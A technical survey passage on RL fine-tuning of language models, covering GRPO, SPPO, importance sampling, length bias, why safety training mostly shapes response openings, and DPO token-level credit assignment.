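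The lead over GRPO is about one point or less, and two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so it could be due to chance. Speed is a stronger argument for SPPO, which Wang and colleagues report matched GRPO's best performance 5.9 times faster. The critic doesn't need to be very accurate for this, as its predictions had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual success rates on 200 held-out prompts.

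Wang and colleagues attribute PPO's poor results to the token-level MDP. They found that its critic separated correct from incorrect solutions only near the end of the text, which left little advantage for the last tokens of a correct solution. But their PPO runs used $\lambda = 1$, so errors in the critic don't bias an update on fresh responses, though reusing a batch for several updates can bring some bias back. If the critic can't tell solutions apart early on, the early tokens get nearly the same weight as in SPPO. And if a solution is already certain to succeed, its remaining tokens should get little credit. The experiments show that SPPO trained better than this version of PPO, but not that PPO did worse because it modelled individual tokens.

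No one has compared SPPO directly with VinePPO. Both groups found that learned critics are poor at judging unfinished reasoning, so the choice between the two methods depends on how much compute it takes to sample enough endings. SPPO also currently requires a reward that marks each response right or wrong, because its critic predicts the probability of success. Wang and colleagues leave open-ended tasks to future research.

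### The argument that this is supervised learning

Samineni and colleagues go further than the advocates of the bandit and argue that reinforcement learning is hardly needed at all. Their case rests on the two structural assumptions mentioned earlier, which they find in the way DeepSeek trained R1: the state is just the record of past actions, and the final reward applies equally to every token. They call the result a degenerate MDP and use it to simplify GRPO. First they drop the KL penalty, because other work had found that it has little effect. Then they assume that all the ratios $\rho_{i,t}$ stay within the clipping range, so that clipping does nothing. With rewards of 1 and 0, all correct responses to a prompt share one positive weight $A^+$ and all wrong ones share a negative weight $A^-$. Finally, they pad every response to the same length, which absorbs the division by $|y_i|$. What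 remains is

$$\frac{1}{G}\left[A^+ \sum_{i\ \text{correct}} \sum_t \rho_{i,t} \;+\; A^- \sum_{i\ \text{wrong}} \sum_t \rho_{i,t}\right]$$

When every token is trained on one final reward, the gradient makes the tokens of correct responses more likely and those of wrong responses less likely. Samineni and colleagues call this filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning. The model writes responses, a checker sorts them, and the model trains on the sorted text.

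The researchers tested the equivalence on two base models from 2024, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and Countdown, which asks for an arithmetic expression that combines three or four given numbers into a target. Each method sampled five responses per prompt. On GSM8K, all the methods performed about equally, raising accuracy from 0.6% to 65% for the smaller model and from 22.7% to 85% for the larger one. On Countdown, accuracy rose from 4.5% to about 45% for the smaller model and from 9.7% to about 70% for the larger one. Training on both correct and wrong Countdown responses did about as well as GRPO, as did training on correct ones alone, given the uncertainty between runs. Training only on wrong responses did much worse. The results are averages over only two random seeds.

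These results don't separate reinforcement learning from an alternative, because all the "supervised" versions sampled their responses from the current policy. If a model raises the log-likelihood of its own samples in proportion to a weight $w$, the average update is $\mathbb{E}[w\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$, which is the policy gradient with $w$ as the reward. The three versions use these weights:

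| Training data | Weight if correct | Weight if wrong | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses only | 1 | 0 | reward with baseline 0 |
| Both | 0.5 | −0.5 | reward with baseline 0.5 |
| Wrong responses only | 0 | −1 | reward with baseline 1 |

Apart from details such as how the code averages the loss, all three are REINFORCE with different constant baselines, so they have the same average gradient but different amounts of noise. This can also explain the failure on Countdown. When a model solves fewer than 10% of the problems, a baseline of 1 gives nearly every response a weight of −1, and the few correct ones contribute nothing to the update.

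*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) notes that the filtered methods in this comparison drew new samples at every iteration. Such sampling is most of what distinguishes the policy gradient from imitating a fixed collection of text. A clearer test would train on a fixed set of filtered responses, which soon stop being samples from the current policy.

The steps that Samineni and colleagues set aside also differ in importance. Their tests of the KL penalty were inconclusive. Removing it lowered accuracy on Countdown in one set of results, but the small model did slightly better without it in another. Clipping has no effect on the first update after sampling, when every ratio is 1, but it can determine whether later updates remain stable.

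Neither structural assumption makes the method invalid. Because the state includes all earlier tokens, a reward for the final text can depend on the whole response. Giving every token the same weight produces an estimate of the gradient that, on average, accounts for each token's effect on what follows. The final reward is a sample of the return from each intermediate state, so Samineni and colleagues are mistaken when they write that equal weights ignore that return. Their suggestion that reinforcement learning may only draw out abilities already in the base model could still be right, but renaming the algorithm can't establish it, because the name doesn't change what the updates do.

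They also describe GRPO's weights as a measure of difficulty, with small weights for very easy and very hard questions. The total weight of a group of responses follows this pattern, but the weight of each response does not. A correct response has a weight of 1 when half the responses are correct, and 3 when only a tenth are. Compared with Dr. GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation shifts weight towards very easy and very hard questions. In a simulation with 6,000 prompts, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) found that prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% received 17.0% of the total update under GRPO and 14.3% under Dr. GRPO.

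### Why responses grow longer

DeepSeek said R1's responses grew longer during training because the model was learning to reflect on and check its work. Samineni and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, which is that GRPO divides each response's weight by the number of tokens in the response. If a wrong response has a weight of −1, each token receives −0.01 when the response has 100 tokens and −0.001 when it has 1,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among correct answers, it favours short ones because each of their tokens receives a larger positive weight.

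In their Countdown run with the 1.5B model, wrong responses grew longer while correct ones stayed fairly stable in length. This fits the argument, but selection may explain part of the pattern. As the number of wrong responses fell during training, the remaining ones came increasingly from hard problems, which may have needed longer attempts from the start.

The paper attributes the length bias to equal credit combined with division by length, but the division alone is enough to cause it. Without the division, the average gradient equals the gradient of the expected reward, and length matters only if it changes the reward. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* traces the bias to the division and finds the same division in several open-source versions of PPO, which can give every token a different advantage. The padding in the reduction to supervised learning also hides the effect of the division,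 because it treats all responses as equally long.

### Responses from an older policy

So far the responses have come from the policy that is being updated. In practice, training systems often split a large batch into several parts and update the model after each one, so the later parts come from an older policy. The software that generates text also computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model, even with the same weights. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each sample according to how much more or less likely it is now. If $\mu$ is the policy that wrote the responses and $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)/\mu(y_t \mid s_t)$, the exact gradient is

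$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} \rho_t\right) R(x, y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The sequence-level ratio is the product of the per-token ratios, and it can become very large or very small over a long response. If the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently by 0.05, the product over 10,000 tokens is typically off by a factor of about 150 in either direction. A few responses then dominate the batch.

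PPO and GRPO instead multiply each token's term by its own ratio:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[R(x, y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \rho_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

This corrects the choice of token at each prefix, but the prefixes still occur as often as they did under the old policy, and the continuations still come from that policy. Between rounds of sampling, the method optimises each next-token distribution using fixed scores, although these already include each token's expected effect on later ones. Han and Hu describe the result as the gradient of a surrogate objective. When the two policies are identical, every ratio is 1 and both formulas reduce to the ordinary policy gradient.

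Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, show how the two are related when the policies are close. They write each ratio as $1 + \delta_t$ and multiply out:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 + \delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t$$

Differentiating the right-hand side gives the token-level formula, which is therefore a first-order approximation to the exact one. With two ratios of 1.1, the product is 1.21 and the approximation is 1.20. With a thousand ratios of 1.01, the product is about 21,000 and the approximation is 11. The approximation is therefore accurate only if the combined change over the response is small, as well as each ratio being close to 1. This is harder to achieve for long responses unless increases and decreases cancel.

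Zheng and colleagues give two conditions for this: the generating and training software must agree closely on the probabilities, and the policy must have changed little since it wrote the responses. Both are harder to meet in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. A tiny numerical difference can change which subnetworks are used, and so change the probabilities abruptly. Routing Replay prevents this by recording which subnetworks the model used and reusing them during training. This keeps the ratios closer to 1, but the model being trained then differs slightly from the one that will choose its subnetworks freely.

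The experiments testing these conditions used a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model from 2025, with 4,096 mathematics problems and a reward of 1 or 0. The generating software ran at lower numerical precision than the training software to make the test demanding. With one update per batch, the plain policy gradient with token-level ratios had the best scores and the most stable training. Training collapsed quickly without the correction for the difference between the generating and training software. Dividing by response length kept training stable but lowered the scores, which is consistent with the argument about length bias. Routing Replay did not help in this setting.

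With two, four or eight updates per batch, training needed both clipping and Routing Replay to avoid early collapse. On preference data, Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss and that removing it did no harm. The two findings are compatible because their policy changed little between rounds of sampling.

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which Zheng had also led earlier in 2025, works at the sequence level. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that a reward for the whole response should be paired with a ratio for the whole response. To avoid extreme values, GSPO uses the geometric mean of the token ratios, $s = (\prod_t \rho_t)^{1/T}$. As *HISPO* (2026) describes, every token in a response then has the same correction factor, and GSPO clips the response as a unit.

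But the geometric mean is no longer the exact correction, which is the product of the ratios. For a thousand ratios of 1.01, the geometric mean is 1.01 and the product is about 21,000. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore classes both GSPO's ratio and the token-level ratio as biased. It proposes multiplying the ratios up to and including each token, which corrects for how often the current policy would reach that prefix and choose that token. Estimates using this product still become less accurate towards the end of a long response. The product also doesn't correct for the tokens that follow, so the token's advantage has to be right as well.

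GSPO's benefit may come mainly from its clipping. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics using GSPO's clipping, with and without its ratio, and the two learning curves mostly overlapped. Zheng and colleagues left the comparison between clipping whole responses and clipping single tokens to future work.

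## Which parts of a response the training signal reaches

When one final reward trains every token, the average update at each position depends on how much the choice of token there changes the expected reward. If an early token determines the reward, the average update to later tokens is zero. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, uses this to explain why safety training mostly changes how a response begins.

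### Expected harm as a martingale

Young gives each complete response a harm score between 0 and 1, and minimises $\lambda$ times the expected harm plus the KL divergence from the reference model. This is the usual objective with minus the harm as the reward and $\beta = 1/\lambda$. The main quantity is the expected harm given the first $t$ tokens, when the current policy writes the rest:

$$h_t = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Harm}(y) \mid y_1, \dots, y_t\big]$$

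The average of $h_t$ over the possible next tokens is $h_{t-1}$, which makes the sequence a martingale. Its changes $\Delta_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$ are uncorrelated and add up to the difference between the actual harm and its average, so the variance of harm is the sum of their variances. Young calls the variance of $\Delta_t$ the harm information $I_t$ of position $t$.

The policy gradient identity then takes the form

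$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}] = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The second term in the covariance is the score function, the change in weights that would make the token more likely. If every possible next token after a prefix leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero. The formula is the advantage form of the policy gradient in different notation, since $\Delta_t$ is the advantage with its sign reversed. Young adds an analysis of where in the response the covariance is zero. The harm horizon is the smallest $k$ such that harm depends only on the first $k$ tokens, and every later position contributes exactly zero to the gradient.

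Suppose a model responds to a harmful request with three tokens, where the probabilities are invented for illustration. The first token is a refusal 80% of the time (harm 0) and compliance 20% of the time. After a compliant opening, the model gives usable instructions 90% of the time (harm 1) and useless generalities 10% of the time (harm 0). The third token is a closing remark that doesn't affect harm. Expected harm is initially 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

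| Token | Expected harm afterwards | Harm information | Gradient for the log-odds of the harmful option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 0 or 0.9 | 0.130 | 0.144 |
| Content, after compliance | 0 or 1 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Closing remark | unchanged | 0 | 0 |

The closing remark gets no gradient because earlier tokens have already determined the harm. The content token gets little because only a fifth of responses reach that choice. If training cuts compliant openings to 1%, the content token's gradient falls to 0.0009, although the choice matters as much as before.

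### What the exact optimum does

The exact optimum agrees with Young about settled outcomes. If every continuation of a prefix $s$ has the same reward $c$, the optimal token rule gives

$$Q^*(s, a) = V^*(s) = c \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{0} = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)$$

The optimal choice at a prefix doesn't depend on how often the policy reaches that prefix, even if it is rare. With the probabilities above as the reference and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy opens with compliance 2.4% of the time and then gives instructions in 0.04% of those cases. A shallow policy that adjusts only the opening would open with compliance 0.003% of the time, but would then give instructions in 90% of those cases, as the reference does.

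The shallow policy is close to optimal, but not quite there. Its reward minus penalty is −0.0223, compared with −0.0198 for the optimum and −0.18 for the reference, so it achieves 98% of the possible improvement. Young's conclusion that standard objectives can't produce deep alignment, "regardless of optimization quality", is therefore too strong. It holds for prefixes that already settle the harm, but no continuation can lower the score after those, so there is nothing to recover. Where recovery is still possible, it improves the objective, but by so little that training may never teach the model to correct a response that begins badly.

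### Divergence by token position

Young set out to explain a measurement that Qi, Panda and colleagues reported in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). They compared the next-token distributions of safety-trained models and their base versions at each token of harmful answers to 330 instructions. In Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, both now long outdated, the KL divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. The opening tokens also largely determined the rest of the response. When the researchers began the base Llama's responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1% without any safety training.

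Their explanation resembles the content token case above. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful text and then refuse. During reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal is rarely penalised for what it would have written after a different opening.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found the same decline in Llama 3.1 8B (2024), where the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start of responses to about 0.5 later.

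Training for correct answers produces a different pattern of changes across the response. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared versions of Qwen2.5-32B (2024) before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. In solutions written by the trained model, the two versions' next-token distributions were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions under one training method and more than 98% under another. The average divergence was highest at the start, fell in the middle and rose modestly at the end, with isolated peaks throughout. The team links the late rise to how the model formats its answer and when it stops.

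Divergence late in a harmful text that a trained model would rarely write indicates whether training changed how the model would continue that text, whereas divergence on the model's own text shows where training changed its usual choices.

Newer safety methods can also spread the change over more of the response. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains reasoning models with rewards that software can verify, and reports a divergence that stays high throughout responses to safety prompts but low on general ones. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to assess the user's intent, write down a decision to comply or refuse, and then reply. It reports that the divergence caused by training spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. This fits Young's account, but it is weak evidence because the paper computes the divergence on text from the base model. That text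 contains no assessment or decision, so the peak matches the decision only by position.

### Training on the beginnings of responses

An early signal could also come from the preference data. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut the ends off both responses in each comparison and trained reward models on what remained. The table gives each model's accuracy in picking the better of two responses on RewardBench, a standard test. All the reward models started from Gemma-2B, a small model from 2024.

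| Preference data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| RLHFlow | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 55.6 |
| SHP, written by people | 70.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 68.8 | 67.1 |

Llama-3.1-8B improved about as much from DPO training on the first halves of the compared responses as from training on the full responses. Its length-adjusted win rate against a standard baseline was 21.5% before training, 24.9% after training on full responses and 25.2% after training on first halves. Training on only the first quarters produced no gain, with a win rate of 21.1%.

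Half a response is much more than an opening phrase, and some large changes don't show up in the totals. With the Skywork data, using only the first half of each response lowered accuracy on ordinary chat from 80.7% to 73.2% but raised it on reasoning from 70.4% to 77.7%. Cutting both responses by the same percentage also leaves the longer one longer, so any preference for length remains.

The preference labels applied to full responses, and a good beginning can predict a good ending without being the reason people preferred the response. The experiment therefore shows where a reward model can find evidence of quality, but not which text people cared about. The paper warns that training on truncated data may improve benchmark scores while moving a model further from human values. Young raises the related problem that a learned reward model may have an early horizon even if the harm it should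 measure does not.

### A penalty for failing to recover

Young's remedy adds a new term to the objective:

$$\mu\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1}\big(1 - \pi_\theta(\mathcal{R} \mid y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

$Q$ is a fixed distribution of harmful text that the model would rarely generate, and $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of recovery tokens such as "Sorry". At every position in the harmful text, the training objective penalizes the probability that the model's next token is not a recovery token. $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\gamma$ can weaken it at later positions.

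The new term adds a sum of separate per-token objectives to an objective for the whole episode. $Q$ supplies the prefixes, so the model's earlier choices don't affect which ones appear. Each penalty depends only on the next-token distribution. A recovery token therefore earns full credit even if the harmful text resumes straight after it. Whether the refusal continues depends on the original harm term and the model's existing tendencies.

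Young calculates the cost in divergence exactly for positions where harm is settled. If the reference model gives recovery tokens a total probability $p_0$, the penalty adds $b = \mu\gamma^{t-1}$ to their log-odds:

$$p = \sigma\left(\log \frac{p_0}{1 - p_0} + b\right), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = b\,p - \log\big(1 - p_0 + p_0 e^{b}\big)$$

Raising the chance of recovery from 1% to 50% requires $b = 4.6$ and produces a divergence of 1.6 at that position. Raising it from one in a million to 50% requires $b = 13.8$ and produces a divergence of 6.2. With $\gamma = 1$, this divergence is added at every position, so the total grows with the length of the text. A smaller $\gamma$ limits the total, but the protection fades at later positions.

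These totals average over the harmful text in $Q$, whereas the ordinary KL penalty weights each prefix by how often the policy reaches it. A divergence of 1.6 at a prefix that occurs in one response out of a thousand adds only 0.0016 to that penalty. Young infers a trade-off between deep alignment and general ability, but any loss of ability must come mainly from side effects on ordinary text, which only experiments can measure.

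In 2024, Qi, Panda and colleagues had already tried a supervised version on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They used 256 examples, many of which began with up to 100 tokens of harmful text and then switched to a refusal, along with ordinary instructions to preserve the model's usefulness. The divergence at later tokens rose, while the model's win rate on general instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Bach and colleagues used a different per-token penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that are more probable under the base model than under the safety-trained one. Applying it during generation raised the divergence on harmful prompts to between 6 and 10, yet most scores on general benchmarks changed by no more than two points.

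Recovery training can also use the episode objective alone. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, begin some training episodes with flawed reasoning from another model. The trained model writes the rest and receives an ordinary reward for its final response. Some of the flawed reasoning is unsafe and some is needlessly cautious, so refusing everything doesn't maximize reward.

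They tested this on two reasoning models that DeepSeek released in early 2025. Compared with the same reinforcement learning without flawed prefixes, average safety scores rose by 12.3% on openly harmful requests and 21.0% on disguised ones, and helpfulness rose by 7.8% on harmless requests that models tend to refuse. A final reward can therefore teach a model to recover from flawed prefixes if training includes them. This supports the view that such prefixes were too rare in ordinary training, rather than that their outcomes were already settled.

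### Limits of the horizon argument

A language model uses the same weights at every position, so an update that changes the opening of a response also changes later predictions. Young includes this effect in an appendix but argues that it can't matter for safety, because no token after the horizon affects harm. Young predicts that a trained model's later distributions will differ from the base model's without making recovery more likely.

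Results from Ma and colleagues contradict that prediction in at least one case. In one version of their training, the reward checks only the written decision and whether any reply follows, so the wording of the reply can't affect it. When the researchers replaced the decision with the wrong one in 104 test conversations, the trained models' replies were still much safer than those of untrained models. For Llama-3.1-8B, they were about as safe as with the model's own decision. Young's proof rules out a direct training signal after the horizon, but changes to the weights can still affect the text there. That text may also affect the actual harm, even if it can't change the reward in training.

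Young also shows that each position's divergence from the reference at the optimum is at most proportional to $\lambda^2 I_t$. The main proof assumes that each position has its own parameters and that the harm penalty is weak (large $\beta$). In the three-token example, the average divergence at the second token is 14% of that at the first under the weak-penalty formula, but the exact figure at $\beta = 0.1$ is 39%.

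The argument also holds only if the opening of a response can determine its reward. Whether a model refuses is often clear within a few words, but the correctness of a calculation may depend on its last digit. If a summary makes ten claims and each false one lowers the reward by the same amount, the training signal reaches all ten. Shallow training therefore results from particular rewards and habits of writing, not from whole-response rewards in general.

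### Predictable continuations as a rival explanation

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, attribute shallow alignment to the predictability of text. Once a refusal has begun, the base model can already continue it, so there is little for training to correct in the later tokens. They call this tendency to extend the current text autoregressive consistency. As an idealisation, they assume that the base model gives each later token a probability above $1 - \epsilon$. The gradient of the next-token probabilities is then smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ bounds how strongly the weights affect the model's raw scores. They prove that supervised fine-tuning and DPO therefore leave later positions almost unchanged.

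Their measurements support the tendency more than the theorem. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ the bound is $C$, which implies no suppression. In a supervised update at that probability, the gradient on the token's raw score is still half as large as it would be at a probability near zero.

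The two explanations are compatible, and a bound in Young's paper has room for both:

$$\|G_t\|^2 \le \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\big[\mathrm{Var}(h_t \mid y_{<t}) \cdot \mathrm{tr}\, F_t\big]$$

Here $G_t$ is the contribution of position $t$ to the gradient, and $\mathrm{tr}\, F_t$ is the average squared length of the score function. The variance is zero when the outcome is settled, however unpredictable the wording, while $\mathrm{tr}\, F_t$ is usually small when the next token is nearly certain. For a refusal whose later sentences could take many forms, Young's account predicts no average signal from the reward in those sentences, but predictability alone would allow one. In supervised training, only the explanation based on predictability applies directly, because the loss trains the model to copy each token whether or not it affects harm.

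A third explanation, from Bach and colleagues, is that gradients weaken at later positions because those tokens depend on a longer context. If so, the same weakening should appear in any training on long text. However, *Sparse but Critical* found that supervised fine-tuning changed predictions across the whole response, and that the changes from reinforcement learning increased again near the end. Position alone is therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

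## Learning token scores from comparisons of whole responses

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on people's comparisons of finished responses, and the trained model then provides a score for every token. Unlike most of the methods for dividing a reward in the last two sections, DPO needs neither a reward to start from nor responses that the policy writes during training. Several later methods use such scores as token-level rewards. Because people compare only whole responses, something other than the comparisons has to determine how credit is divided among the tokens.

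### From the best policy to a loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from the earlier formula for the best policy, solved for the reward:

$$R(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ has a term for every possible response, so no one can compute it. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses have the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ then gives a loss that depends only on the policy:

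$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(u)\big], \qquad u = \beta\,\big(\ell_\theta(y_w) - \ell_\theta(y_l)\big)$$

Here $\ell_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the log-ratio of a response.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, and training has made the preferred response ten times as likely as it was under the reference model and the rejected one a tenth as likely. Then $u = 0.46$, and the predicted probability that a person chooses the preferred response is 61%.

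Minimising this loss is supervised learning on a fixed set of comparisons. It leads to the same optimum as RLHF if people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the comparisons cover all the responses that matter, and the network can represent the optimal policy. The 2023 paper left open how well a DPO policy generalises to new text compared with an explicit reward model.

The gradient shows how DPO treats individual tokens:

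$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(-u)\left(\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid s_{w,t}) - \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid s_{l,t})\right)\right]$$

The factor $\sigma(-u)$ is the probability the model gives the wrong choice, so pairs it already confidently ranks correctly count for less. Within a pair, every token of the preferred response has the same weight, and every token of the rejected response has the negative of that weight. DPO therefore spreads credit as evenly as training on one final reward does. Any differences between token scores come from what the model learns across many pairs.

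### The score of each token

The log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. By the earlier next-token rule, each of these, multiplied by $\beta$, is the token's optimal advantage when the policy is optimal. Rafailov and colleagues write it in terms of token rewards:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s, a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

where $s'$ is the prefix after adding token $a$. Summing over each response and taking the difference gives the preference probability:

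$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(\sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_{w,t} \mid s_{w,t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,t} \mid s_{w,t})} - \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_{l,t} \mid s_{l,t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,t} \mid s_{l,t})}\right)$$

This is the DPO formula again, derived from the token-level MDP instead of the whole-response bandit. The value of the prompt, $V^*(x)$, cancels just as $Z(x)$ did.

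Any policy that gives every token nonzero probability is optimal for some reward, namely its own log-ratios. The token scores from DPO are therefore always the optimal advantages of some reward, even after training on random labels, so this property doesn't show that the model has learned which tokens people care about. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that how close the scores come to the true advantages depends on the training data.

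### Many divisions of credit fit the same comparisons

Potential-based shaping, a technique from 1999, adds to each token's reward the change in a function $\Phi$ of the prefix, called the potential:

$$r'(s, a) = r(s, a) + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Summed over a whole response, the added terms cancel except at the two ends. If $\Phi$ is zero for finished responses, every response to the prompt $x$ loses the same amount, $\Phi(x)$, so the predicted comparisons and the best policy stay the same.

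Conversely, for text, any two sets of token rewards that give the same totals differ only by a potential. Only one sequence of tokens leads to each prefix, so the difference between their running totals depends only on the prefix and can serve as that potential. Comparisons of finished responses can therefore determine the totals, up to a constant for each prompt, but they leave one number undetermined for every unfinished prefix.

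In the earlier two-token example, the responses Ac, Ad, Bc and Bd have rewards of 2, −2, 1 and 1, and the reference model chooses each token half the time. The table shows three ways to divide these rewards.

| Token | All reward at the end | DPO optimum, $\beta = 1$ | Change in average reward under the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.15 | −0.50 |
| B | 0 | −0.18 | 0.50 |
| c after A | 2 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
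| d after A | −2 | −3.33 | −2.00 |
| c or d after B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total for Ac | 2 | 0.82 | 1.50 |
| Total for Bc | 1 | −0.18 | 0.50 |

Ac scores 1 point higher than Bc in every column, so all three columns predict that people choose Ac 73% of the time. But opening with A raises the response's score in one column and lowers it in another.

DPO selects the middle column because the probabilities of the next token must sum to one, which allows exactly one set of scores for each set of totals. The choice depends on the form of the model and the strength of the penalty, not on people's judgements. With $\beta = 10$, the same preferences would give A a score of −0.41 instead of 0.15, because a policy that must stay close to the reference model often follows A with d.

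Shaping also explains a theorem in *From r to Q\**. Any token reward can be shaped with some potential into an equivalent reward that has the form of a log-ratio. DPO can therefore find the best policy for any token reward, provided that the compared responses share a prompt and are complete.

Some plausible token scores are not safe to add up. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the advantages of any policy can serve as rewards without changing which behaviour is best, whereas $Q$-values can lead to worse behaviour. In the example, the $Q$-values under the reference model are 0 for A and 2 for the c that follows it, but 1 for B and 1 for the token after it. Both paths add up to 2, although Ac is the better response. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the general condition that step rewards are safe only if every action that maximises their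 sum also maximises the final outcome, so even a tie with a worse action makes them unsafe.

### What the scores looked like in 2024

Rafailov and colleagues tested their interpretation on Pythia 2.8B, a now very outdated open model, which they trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a job applicant had asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000, was offered 38,000 for an entry-level position, and wondered whether to negotiate. The researchers changed a correct summary to say that the offer was 250,000 and the job was a management position. When they coloured each token by its log-ratio, both errors stood out, while the scores of the other tokens hardly changed. The second error was still visible after the first, so the first had not distorted the scores of all the tokens after it.

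The researchers call these observations qualitative and ask for larger studies. A few examples can't show how often the scores identify an error. Wrong facts are also the easiest errors to locate because the mistake is in one or two words, while a summary that leaves out the main point may have no wrong words to mark.

They also used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial responses at each step. If the model's probabilities reflect reward, a search for more probable text should also find better text. GPT-4 compared the model's summaries with the human-preferred ones on 256 test prompts, and the share of the model's summaries it preferred rose by 10–15% with five beams instead of one. With more beams, that share fell and the summaries became very long, which the researchers attribute to over-optimisation of an imperfect reward. The comparison covers only DPO models,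 so it doesn't show how much the same search would have helped before preference training.

The token scores also account for a puzzling side effect, which is that DPO often makes the preferred responses less likely. Averaged over tokens that the reference model would choose, the log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)}\right] = -\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

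The average score of responses sampled from the reference model starts at zero and can't be positive, so it falls as soon as the policy moves away from that model. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses first, which makes those responses typical of it, so their scores tend to fall too. The loss can still shrink because the scores of the rejected responses fall further. The lost probability goes to responses outside the data, which no one has compared.

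### Feeding the scores to PPO

Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, turn the scores into rewards for reinforcement learning. Their method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), first trains a model $\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}$ with DPO. It then runs PPO on a new copy of the starting model, with this reward at each token:

$$r_t = \beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} - \beta_2 \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

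The last token also receives a score from a small ordinary reward model, which keeps responses from becoming extremely long or short. Without that score, and with $\beta_1 = \beta_2$, the best policy would be the DPO model itself, so PPO could only reproduce it.

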